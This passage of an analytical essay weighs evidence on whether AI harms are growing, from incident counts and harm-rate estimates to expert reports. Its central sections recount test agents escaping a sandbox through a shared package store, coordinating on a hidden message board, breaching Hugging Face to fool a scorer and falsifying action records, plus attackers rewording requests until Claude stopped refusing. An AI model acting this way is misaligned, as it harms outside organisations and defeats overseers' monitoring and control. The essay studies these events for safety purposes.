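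Williams and Scurrell take the rising counts as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check its safety. They may be right, but the counts would also rise if safety checks had kept pace but journalists had become more interested in AI.

### Why incidents per user is not a rate of harm

Dividing the 149 incidents of 2023 by 100 million weekly users gives about 1.5 incidents per million users. For 2025 the same calculation gives 0.4, a fall of roughly 70 per cent. If the comparison starts from the 140 million users of January 2024 instead, the fall is 60 per cent. Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology might take this as evidence that society is adapting to it.

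The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

Recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

If uses rose eightfold and recorded incidents rose 2.4 times, recorded incidents per use fell by 70 per cent. The totals fit at least three explanations equally well. AI may have become 70 per cent less harmful per use while the share of harms recorded stayed the same. AI may have remained just as harmful per use while the share recorded fell, for example from 10 to 3 per cent, because editors could not keep up or journalists lost interest in familiar scams. Or public awareness may have doubled the share recorded, in which case harm per use fell by 85 per cent.

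The calculation also combines different activities, since the database includes crashes by self-driving cars and wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, neither of which involves ChatGPT. Many victims never use the system that harms them. In 2023, for example, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates. Weekly users also vary in how much they use ChatGPT, and may ask one question or several hundred.

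Incidents are not directly comparable, because one database entry can cover a single instance of harm or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025. The 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, almost all from two entries that summarised behaviour across whole platforms. Recorded harm of this kind therefore grew sixfold when counted by entries, but more than five-thousandfold when counted by instances.

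### Two better estimates

A true rate of harm requires data on harm and exposure from the same activity. Mengesha and colleagues first specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period, then estimate harm and exposure separately. Their two most informative examples are from the United States.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars: distance driven | 57 million miles | 187 million miles |
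| Crashes with injury or property damage | 537 | 1,021 |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 |
| Chatbots: conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share of conversations with such a response | 60% | 33% |

In both cases total harm rose while harm per use fell by more than 40 per cent. The evidence on cars is stronger, because a regulator requires companies to report crashes whether or not journalists cover them. The distance driven is less certain. Mengesha and colleagues estimated it partly from Waymo's share of the industry, taking the average of two estimates, 49 and 68 per cent. With the higher share, the rate for 2025 would be about 7.5 crashes per million miles, still lower than in 2024.

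The chatbot estimate rests mainly on figures from OpenAI, which Mengesha and colleagues applied to every company's chatbots. OpenAI said about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's test results for successive models in difficult conversations of this kind to estimate that the default model responded acceptably about 40 per cent of the time until July 2025, 80 per cent in August and September, and 92 per cent from October. Because OpenAI tested difficult conversations, the totals in the table probably overstate the number of bad responses. When Mengesha and colleagues simulated the uncertainty in their estimates, they gave only a 59 per cent weight to the conclusion that harm per conversation had fallen as exposure grew.

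On the same assumptions, American users had about 31,000 conversations a week with bad responses in January 2024. The number climbed as use grew, then fell after the new models arrived, a drop the yearly totals don't show. By December 2025 it was about 29,000, although use had grown sevenfold. If OpenAI's figures are right, a developer can sometimes reduce a known harm faster than its product spreads.

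This improvement supports the view that familiar harms respond to ordinary remedies. But it came from changes to the model, while Narayanan and Kapoor have more confidence in defences outside the model. It also came late, when hundreds of millions of people were already using ChatGPT and families had begun to sue chatbot companies over the deaths of relatives.

Neither example involves deliberate misuse, and Mengesha and colleagues could rarely estimate a rate for that. Attackers do not report how often they use AI, and failed attacks usually go unrecorded. Verizon, which collects reports of security breaches, recorded 927 in the financial sector in one year and 1,300 in the next. Its figure for large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50, probably because different organisations had contributed data. No available source separates the breaches in which attackers used AI from the rest.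 So the clearest evidence that harm per use is falling comes from accidents and bad advice, and it can't be applied to misuse, where greater capability may help the attacker.

### Kinds of harm and their severity

Even if nobody can calculate incident rates, the incident record might show a change in AI's risk profile, because new kinds of harm could appear or old ones become more severe. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker. Malicious use of AI accounts for 567 of them (38 per cent), failures and limitations of AI systems for 21 per cent, discrimination and toxic content for 16 per cent, and misinformation for 13 per cent. These are totals for all years, so they do not show which categories grew.

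*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. Such reports were rare until about 2020, then rose sharply, and rose even faster after 2022. Reports of malicious use grew quickly from 2023 to 2025, which fits the spread of sexual deepfakes. Reports of AI being used in settings unsuitable for children, such as a chatbot that discussed adult topics with 13-year-olds, also grew quickly in those years. Sexualised depiction was the most common specific harm, with 316 cases. There were also 131 cases of sexual exploitation, 79 of compulsive use and 69 of self-harm.

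Jiao and colleagues also recorded the failure most directly responsible for each incident. In 779 cases, or 59 per cent, the failure was in how people designed, deployed or governed the product. Misuse accounted for 297 cases, faults in the model's behaviour for 196, and privacy failures for 59. Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models alone cannot anticipate most of the harms that children suffer. They treat these results as provisional because pairs of coders agreed only moderately on the type of failure.

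Each incident was assigned only one cause, which can hide what capability contributed. The small share assigned to model faults may therefore give less support than it seems to for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that most of the danger lies in how people use AI. The fake images in Almendralejo count as malicious use, although the students could not have made them so easily without a capable image generator. Near Baltimore, a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. This counts as a technical failure, although the worst of the harm came from sending police before anyone had checked the image. If better models shift harm from failures to competent misuse, as Chin argues, people who expect new dangers would also expect few incidents to result from model faults.

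Some of the growth is in old crimes that AI has made easier. After the American retailer Joann filed for bankruptcy in January 2025, fraudsters copied its website to steal customers' card details. Stanford HAI notes that new tools can copy a site in minutes and translate it into several languages without any programming, so smaller brands have become worthwhile targets. Emotional relationships between teenagers and chatbots have fewer precedents and are a better candidate for a new risk, because they can cause harm even if no adult intends it and no single message looks dangerous.

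There is no good evidence on whether incidents have become more severe. The MIT tracker rates each incident on ten kinds of harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred effects. Giudici and colleagues measured how unevenly these ratings are distributed and found that they were most concentrated for environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democratic harm. This may help officials decide which categories to examine first, but it compares kinds of harm rather than years. The AI Incident Database also has labels for types of harm, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors fill them in inconsistently.

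Severity ratings could mislead even if every recorded incident had one. Suppose newspapers stop covering minor chatbot errors because readers have grown used to them, but still report every death. The average recorded incident would become more severe even though the incidents themselves had not changed.

Each view can explain the data on harm. A normal technology would be expected to produce more incidents but less harm per use, and the cars and chatbots fit that pattern. Kasirzadeh could accept the same figures and point to the rising totals, as could Kulveit and colleagues. They predict that damage will outpace repair, but the databases record when a harm happened and not whether anyone repaired it. People who fear a sudden loss of control expect little or no warning in the incident record, so the recent rise in incidents does not strongly support their view.

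### AI's contribution to AI research

The views differ most over recursive self-improvement, so evidence that AI was speeding up its own development would distinguish between them better than any count of incidents.

The share of research that AI does at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI is only part of that evidence, because a large share can come with a fairly small increase in speed. If AI did a quarter of a company's research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the company would work 1.33 times as fast. If AI did half, the company would work twice as fast. People also have to choose the tasks and check the results, so the real gains would be smaller.

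In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. Better AI speeds up research, but further improvements usually become harder to find. Suppose each doubling of capability takes twice as much research as the one before. Without more staff and computers, progress would then accelerate only if each doubling made research more than twice as fast. If each doubling made research 1.5 times as fast, the next would take a third longer than the last, whereas at 2.5 times it would take 20 per cent less time.

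The estimate supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view for now, but it is less reassuring about the future. Each new model may strengthen the feedback loop, which can approach its threshold without any visible acceleration in progress. METR's time horizons cannot settle the question alone, because they lengthened while companies were also spending far more on computing. The clearest sign of self-sustaining progress would be time horizons that doubled faster and faster while spending and staff stayed level.

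## Incidents of 2025 and 2026 and the rival explanations of them

Counts of incidents cannot show why each one happened. In 2025 and 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations, sometimes because people told them to and sometimes without being told to. Investigators have published unusually detailed evidence of what caused one of these attacks, the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Attacks that people directed

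In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had got into a few. Human operators chose the targets, built the software that ran the operation and approved the main steps. They tricked Claude into helping by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to work for a security company. Claude explored the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code and sorted the stolen data. It sometimes made things up, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

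Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. If that is right, the same staff could run five to ten times as many attacks, provided their remaining tasks took no longer than before.

Gambit Security, an Israeli company, reported in February 2026 that a single unidentified hacker had used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of Mexican government data, including tax and voter records. The hacker chose the targets and kept rewording requests until Claude stopped refusing. Claude then found weaknesses and wrote the programs that exploited them. Some of the Mexican agencies said they had found no evidence of a break-in.

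The motives, targets and losses in both cases would have been familiar ten years ago, but AI changed how many people such an attack needs and how skilled they have to be.

### How agents reached Hugging Face

Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts developers' AI models and datasets, while trying to score well on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Nobody directed the attack. The two fullest accounts are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers produced with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

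In each ExploitGym task, the agent is told about a flaw in a particular program and must use it to retrieve a piece of secret text. OpenAI switched off its usual safety filters to measure the models' full ability, and ran the test in a sandbox, a closed environment intended to keep agents off the internet and away from one another. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI connected them all to the same internal store of software packages, which they used to get out of the sandbox.

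The trouble began in training two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent faced a spreadsheet task that required online files it could not reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the software store, and happened to leave a file there. Four days later another agent left a note in the store asking others to upload a file it lacked. More agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May they had a working message board and had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet.

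In early July, heavy traffic from agents crashed the store. OpenAI replaced the store, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and within about a day some of them had found a new way to leave messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face passwords that somebody had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. The next morning it got Hugging Face's servers to disclose private files. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join, and about 700 eventually took part. METR estimates that about 95 per cent of them ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 servers, downloaded four private collections of code and gained administrator-level control over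 parts of Hugging Face's systems. They went from a single server to control over several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped early on 12 July for reasons that METR could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest the following day without knowing whose they were. OpenAI did not connect the breach to its own agents until 20 July, after agents had also broken into its systems. OpenAI could still shut them down, so the breach was not a full loss of control, but for several days nobody at the company knew that the agents needed to be stopped.

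### What the agents were after

METR found that hundreds of agents attacked a real company mainly to learn how to fool a check on their answers, rather than to steal the answers, which would be the more obvious explanation. Within hours of setting up the new board, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct answer to any task in the test. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred from it that an AI system would read the record of each agent's actions and reject any answer reached by the wrong method. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

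METR used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Passwords or computers that all the agents could use | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
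| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the first two reasons. OpenAI's simpler account, that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online, is therefore incomplete but not wrong.

The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One coordinator, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Recruiters looked for agents with little working time left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to agree, but some volunteers had already seen an answer by the forbidden route and believed this disqualified them, so they thought they had little to lose.

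Agents also worked on falsifying the record of their actions. In at least 96 of the transcripts METR examined (about 7 per cent), an agent appeared to run one command while the computer ran another. All the cases METR found were small tests, and the agents reasoned about the automated scorer rather than human investigators. METR cannot rule out having missed larger falsifications.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI. Under their agreement with the company, they did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, but METR says that, apart from the gaps it marks, nothing important to its conclusions was removed.

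The transcripts were far too long for people to read, so METR delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Sol made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied but is not confident it would have noticed. The message count is fairly reliable because it comes from stored files, but the findings about motives are less reliable because METR had no time to check the classifications carefully.

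### The causes that OpenAI found

OpenAI attributes the breach to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents in. It also reviewed the research model's training and found that cheating had become more common over time.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time. The website had no way to set one, so the agent took control of the whole machine and changed the time. Training rewarded both actions, which made similar conduct more likely.

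OpenAI examined a training run in which agents that were supposed to work alone sent each other messages. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with agents that should not have had it, rose sharply. Monitoring only the overall rate would have missed this increase. OpenAI thinks the behaviour grew out of training that taught agents to work together through an approved tool.

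The company had also trained the research model to be persistent. Its agents rarely gave up on a task, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and end up on the message board.

Persistence did the most harm on tasks for which no model has ever produced a correct answer. These are 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, but they made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. According to METR, ExploitGym's makers think that between 30 and 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible by the intended route. If they are right, models must have found correct answers to at least 70 of those tasks in some other way.

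OpenAI can remove broken tasks from a test, but they will still come up in ordinary work, where customers ask for files that no longer exist or repairs that need a password nobody has. A good employee reports that the job can't be done, but the research model had learned from its training that looking for another way in is sometimes rewarded.

OpenAI's most reassuring result comes from preliminary experiments in which it replaced the brief instructions it gives research models with the instructions and software of its commercial coding product. The models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell more than 100-fold. A second model, which reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. In AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, clearer instructions also made attacks on simulated internet targets rare.

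That is a large effect for an ordinary remedy, but OpenAI gives only the ratio, for one kind of behaviour in one test. If 5 per cent of agents behaved this way under research conditions, a 100-fold cut would leave one in 2,000, and a company that ran a million agents on comparable tasks would still have 500 cases. The remedy also works only if developers use it, and OpenAI had left it out of the test in which the breach occurred.

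### Other escapes, and what has emerged since October

On 28 July OpenAI said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by its other models, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). But on 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as calling the breach "only one of 80 known incidents". The state alleges that in another of them, in June, OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites.

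The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own statement to the attorney general about how often it had lost control of agents during testing, and is not a count of confirmed attacks (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). No court has ruled on the state's claims. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Without those details, outsiders cannot tell how many of the cases resemble the Hugging Face breach and how many were trivial.

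OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and there is some support for this. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported in October that the models had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed, and that METR was investigating. METR also mentions reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards. One badly designed sandbox or oddly trained model would not explain all of this, but a habit of haste across the industry might.

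### Neglected engineering

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, attributes the breach to OpenAI "sidelining very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented it. In her view, talk of autonomous models with intentions of their own is convenient for the company, because it shifts the blame and advertises how powerful the models are.

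OpenAI's own chronology is the best evidence for her.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | In early July the leaders of incident response still do not know how much the board matters |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm, and staff trace it to ExploitGym agents that are using the board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
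| 5 July | After the store crashes, staff find that agents have had administrator control of it | OpenAI replaces the store, closes the known flaws and resumes testing two days later |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown intruder | OpenAI gets in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | An alarm reveals agents inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stops the test and discovers the link on 20 July |

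Fifty-five days passed between the first warning and the discovery. OpenAI may have been warned even earlier. The Stack cites a *Financial Times* report that people had told the company its approach to training could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. The Stack also quotes Jason Keirstead, a security executive, who thinks the sandboxed agents didn't need access to the kind of shared service they escaped through.

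Neglect explains how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them, but not why they tried or why hundreds of agents that OpenAI had launched separately worked together. A better sandbox would have contained the agents without changing their learned habits, which might have caused trouble later in a less secure environment.

Khlaaf's objection to the word "autonomy" is harder to defend. No person chose Hugging Face as a target or told the agents to attack it, and that is all engineers usually mean by the word. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, went further in saying the system "followed specific instructions" in its prompt, according to Governance Intelligence. METR contradicts him, having found that each agent was instructed to use only the flaw named in its task and warned that other approaches would fail, and that agents acknowledged in their reasoning that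 the attack was out of bounds. Cools is right that people decided to switch off the safeguards.

One can blame the company and also think the technology unusually dangerous. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told The National (2026) that if a chemical company announced that a potent new product had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood, people would demand accountability and stronger safeguards rather than marvel at the chemistry. In this comparison, the two explanations support each other, because the more corrosive the product is, the more negligent it is to keep using the old container.

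Khlaaf's account supports the view that the causes of breaches have not changed, because ignored alarms and shared passwords have led to them for decades. It also supports the view that the remedies have not changed, and OpenAI largely agrees on this point. The company says that isolating systems and limiting permissions "remain as vital as ever", but adds that nobody should trust any single control completely. Basic precautions might not have been enough, because the agents discovered several flaws that neither OpenAI nor the maker of the software store knew about.

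Cooperation between agents also calls for stronger defences. Suppose a sandbox has three independent barriers and each stops 90 per cent of attempts. One attempt in 1,000 gets through all three, so if 1,000 agents each try once, the chance that at least one escapes is 63 per cent. If the agents share a message board, the one that escapes can tell the other 999 how it got out, which it could not do if they were isolated. Layered defence still works, but a company that runs thousands of agents needs many more layers or a reliable way to keep the agents apart.

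### An accident like the Morris worm

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes a calmer view of the breach. The term "normal accident" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that small faults in complex systems will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw, even under flawless management. The essay compares the breach to an early case on the internet.

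On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a 23-year-old student at Cornell University, released a worm that he meant only to measure the size of the internet. Because of a mistake in its code, it overwhelmed the machines it reached. Within hours it had infected about 6,000 of them, roughly a tenth of all the machines on the internet. Administrators who mostly did not know one another analysed the worm overnight and improvised a defence. Five weeks later, a Computer Emergency Response Team based at Carnegie Mellon University was announced, with four part-time staff. Building similar teams around the world, and enough trust for them to share information, took about another 15 years.

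The essay concludes that people should almost welcome accidents like these, as long as they can work out what happened. Morris meant no harm, and his mistake led to defences that later helped against deliberate attackers. The OpenAI agents' messages could be just as instructive.

The comparison fits how the breach came about. Few agents would have looked for a way out without the impossible tasks, and they would not have found one another without the shared store. The comparison fits the seven weeks before the attack less well, because Perrow was describing accidents that good management cannot prevent, and OpenAI's staff had three chances to stop this one before it reached Hugging Face. The essay appeared on 17 August, nine days before METR published its findings, so it could not take them into account. The evidence favours Khlaaf on whether this accident was inevitable, but Perrow could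 still be right that companies running thousands of capable agents will have other accidents.

Unlike the agents, the worm followed fixed instructions, so anyone who had read its code knew everything it could do. When OpenAI closed the flaws that agents had used in June, new agents found another way to communicate within about a day of the restart, and soon afterwards another way onto the internet. Fixing known flaws is therefore a weaker defence against such agents than against a worm, because the agents look for new ones. But the worm caused wider disruption, affecting a tenth of the internet, while the agents mainly harmed one company. The worm also concealed its activity, so that behaviour is not new in software.

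People can learn from an accident only if they can trust the record of it. METR could reconstruct the breach because the agents left their messages in plain view and wrote out their reasoning. If later agents become better at falsifying records, investigators will learn much less from the same sort of accident.

The normal-accident explanation supports the view that the causes of incidents have not changed, and that the general kind of remedy is still a network of people ready to respond. It does not show that change will be gradual enough for that remedy to arrive in time, and the essay says that society does not have "the better part of two decades" to build the institutions it needs. Perrow also drew a less comfortable conclusion from his theory than the essay does. He thought some systems might be so prone to accidents that society should redesign or abandon them.

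### A jump in six months

In a personal essay that August, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that she found the breach far more alarming than she had expected. Six months earlier, a typical publicly known case of reward hacking involved one agent editing a test or opening an answer file. Now more than a thousand agents had tried to cover their tracks and had run joint research projects that outlasted individual members. Compared with those earlier cases, she wrote, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

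She expected that within about six months leading agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. In her scenario, such an operation could compromise the company's monitoring and draw in newer, more capable models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could gain control of the company itself, at a time when governments and armies had come to depend on its systems.

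Cotra's account best explains the size of the breach and the cooperation among agents, which the other explanations pass over. METR identified 533 agents that were active on the board and had been there for at least four hours when the attack began. Over 90 per cent of them soon joined in. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed this, because the agents joined after reading what others had posted. The argument that groups of agents create hazards of their own had little real evidence behind it before July 2026, and the breach provides some.

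Her measure of the jump is much weaker. "Halfway to takeover" has no unit, and she compared the breach with cases that companies had made public. OpenAI's agents had been improvising message boards since May, but the company recognised the pattern only when it looked back after the attack. Some of the apparently sudden change in July had therefore been developing unnoticed.

Another part of the jump may come from the number of agents. Suppose each agent has a 1 per cent chance of discovering a hidden channel. In a test with 50 agents, there is only a 9 per cent chance that two or more will find it and be able to communicate. In a test with 20,000 agents, about 200 will find it. Cooperation would then appear suddenly when a company scaled up its tests, even if no agent had become more inclined to cooperate. The sharp rise in serious unauthorised communication during training suggests that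 agents also became more inclined to cooperate. Nobody has separated the two effects, although OpenAI could do so by running the same model in groups of different sizes.

The agents were also less competent than one would expect from their numbers. In the period METR studied, they never found a general way to fool the scorer, and they spent days trying to evade a check that did not exist. Their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. METR warns that its AI analysts may have exaggerated how impressive the teamwork was. A takeover would also require agents to pursue a common aim long after their tasks had ended, but the aims in these transcripts mostly concerned test scores.

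Cotra could reply that the agents barely tried to deceive people, and might have succeeded if they had put as much effort into fooling investigators as they put into fooling the scorer. That is a fair point about capability, but it leaves open whether agents would acquire such an aim, which METR's investigation did not cover. Her forecast runs until around the end of February 2027. Finding no hidden operation by then would be only weak evidence against her forecast, because a successful one would leave little to see and she predicted only that agents would be able to run one.

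If Cotra is right, change is not gradual, and the public record of misbehaviour is a poor guide to what comes next. The cause could still be the same as before, because she describes the breach as a much larger case of reward hacking.

### An old fault in a new form

OpenAI combines elements of the other explanations. It calls reward hacking a long-standing problem, which it described a decade ago. It also describes the breach as the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization", and expects criminals to use the same method deliberately.

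This is the best available explanation of why the agents misbehaved, because it connects what training rewarded with what the agents later did. But it rests on OpenAI's own review of records that outsiders have not examined. OpenAI also has an interest in presenting the fault as shared by everybody and the breach as an outlier. The outlier claim looks doubtful if the company lost control of agents more than 80 times. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October after working on its safety reports, thinks such failures follow from the way the company works. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises his argument that OpenAI fixes problems only after they emerge. He wants AI companies to build in backup protections, as nuclear plants and airlines do.

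On OpenAI's account, the cause is continuous with earlier AI, but the risk profile now includes groups of agents that attack outsiders without anyone's instructions. Whether this should count as a separate risk depends on what it changes in practice. At a minimum, developers have to test agents in groups as well as singly, and treat testing as a source of harm to people who have never used the product. The research model that did most of the damage was not for sale, so a law or company policy that applied only once a model went on the market would not have covered it.

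Before the breach, the public record of cheating on tests gave a fair idea of the motive but little idea of the scale. OpenAI's training records contained much better warnings, in the rise of serious unauthorised communication and the message board of May. Outsiders could not see those records, and OpenAI did not understand what they meant until after the breach.

That gap may now narrow. In November OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, so it can examine training, which its August investigation had to leave out. The arrangement is voluntary, and as Tom's Guide points out, the companies still have considerable control over what the outsiders see and can tell the public.

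## What expert reports and surveys say

Governments cannot see most of what happens inside AI companies, so they ask panels of experts whether AI has become more dangerous. Two official assessments allow a comparison over time. In October 2023, the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper its officials wrote for the first international summit on AI safety. Bengio and colleagues published the *International AI Safety Report 2026* in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including Kapoor and Kasirzadeh, who hold very different views of the danger.

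### From October 2023 to February 2026

| Hazard | October 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Criminals already use AI to imitate voices and steal passwords | Well documented, but systematic data on how common it is are scarce |
| Disinformation | Some evidence that AI helps campaigns | Documented but not yet widespread |
| Cyberattacks | AI gives attackers limited help, and autonomous attacks are a projection | Criminals and state-linked groups actively use AI |
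| Biological and chemical weapons | Limited impact so far, and unclear whether AI adds anything to a web search | Several developers cannot rule out that their models would help novices |
| Job losses | Possible, but of uncertain size | No effect on total employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations |
| Loss of control | Hypothetical and "hotly disputed" | Beyond current systems, which show early signs of some of the abilities needed |
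| Bias | One of three main societal harms | Outside the report's scope |

Every hazard in the table was already on the British list in 2023. The main change since then is in the evidence. Cyberattacks are the clearest case of a projected hazard that has since been observed, and job losses have been partly observed. The models became more capable of helping with biological weapons, but neither document describes an attack that AI made possible.

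Bengio and colleagues dropped bias from their report because they narrowed it to risks that arise in the most advanced systems, so its absence is not evidence of whether AI became fairer. They also left out privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered along with bias.

The later report has one heading that the earlier paper lacks, on risks to human autonomy. It covers people who stop checking what AI tells them, and "companion" apps with tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness. But the UK government had already warned of over-reliance in 2023, and had quoted a chatbot user who described themselves as "happily retired from human relationships".

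The behaviour of models under test is a better candidate for something new. In 2023 officials called safety testing ad hoc, and blamed a lack of standards and the difficulty of seeing inside a model. They also mentioned that models could keep up a lie in simple deception games. By 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that models regularly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. This behaviour weakens the evidence about every other hazard. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview about the new report, Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

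### The judgement on loss of control, and its date

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues concluded that current AI systems "lack the capabilities" to escape human control. To escape, a system would have to evade oversight, carry out long plans and block attempts to stop it, and combine these abilities in the real world for a long time. Models had shown crude versions of some of these abilities in laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some switched off a simulated monitor, then made false statements about what they had done. But agents still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably plan and book a trip.

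That judgement rests on evidence published before December 2025, and AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Bengio and colleagues had noted the worry that agents might collude, and said there was little evidence either way. Since their report left that question open, it would be unfair to call it wrong because of the breach, but it would also be a mistake to quote its conclusion as a description of the systems of late 2026.

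A United Nations panel of 40 experts published its first report on 1 July 2026, less than two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. Le Poidevin, reporting for Reuters, summarised the panel's message as a warning that nobody can guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Rudaw quotes the report's statement that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions".

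On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a brief about the breach. The announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio, the panel's co-chair, as saying that the conditions researchers had long warned about had now come together outside a laboratory. The agents had a goal that nobody intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed them to. The February report had used the same three conditions. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat its uncertainty as a sign that people will stay in charge.

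The February and September conclusions differ partly because they use different definitions of loss of control, so expert opinion changed less than it appears. For Bengio and colleagues, control is lost only when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. The UN panel counts any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The Hugging Face breach arguably met the second definition for a few days but never the first, because OpenAI could still shut its agents down.

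The panel's default explanation for the breach is that OpenAI neglected basic security, much as Khlaaf says. Its graver concern is that current training methods can give agents goals that nobody assigned. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's reasoning that ordinary mistakes become rarer as a system gets more competent, whereas a system with a bad objective pursues it more effectively as its planning improves. If that is right, the breach is the kind of harm that gets worse as AI advances. The panel also says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a stronger claim than one incident can support, especially since OpenAI had switched off several of the traditional safeguards.

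### What 272 specialists expect by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, is the largest comparison of AI risks. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. After each round, they see the spread of answers and the anonymous reasons behind them, and may revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and reading the reasons clears up misunderstandings about the question. However, the method cannot make a group accurate about events that have never happened.

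The 272 participants came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. They answered from September to November 2025, and 79 per cent completed all three rounds. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

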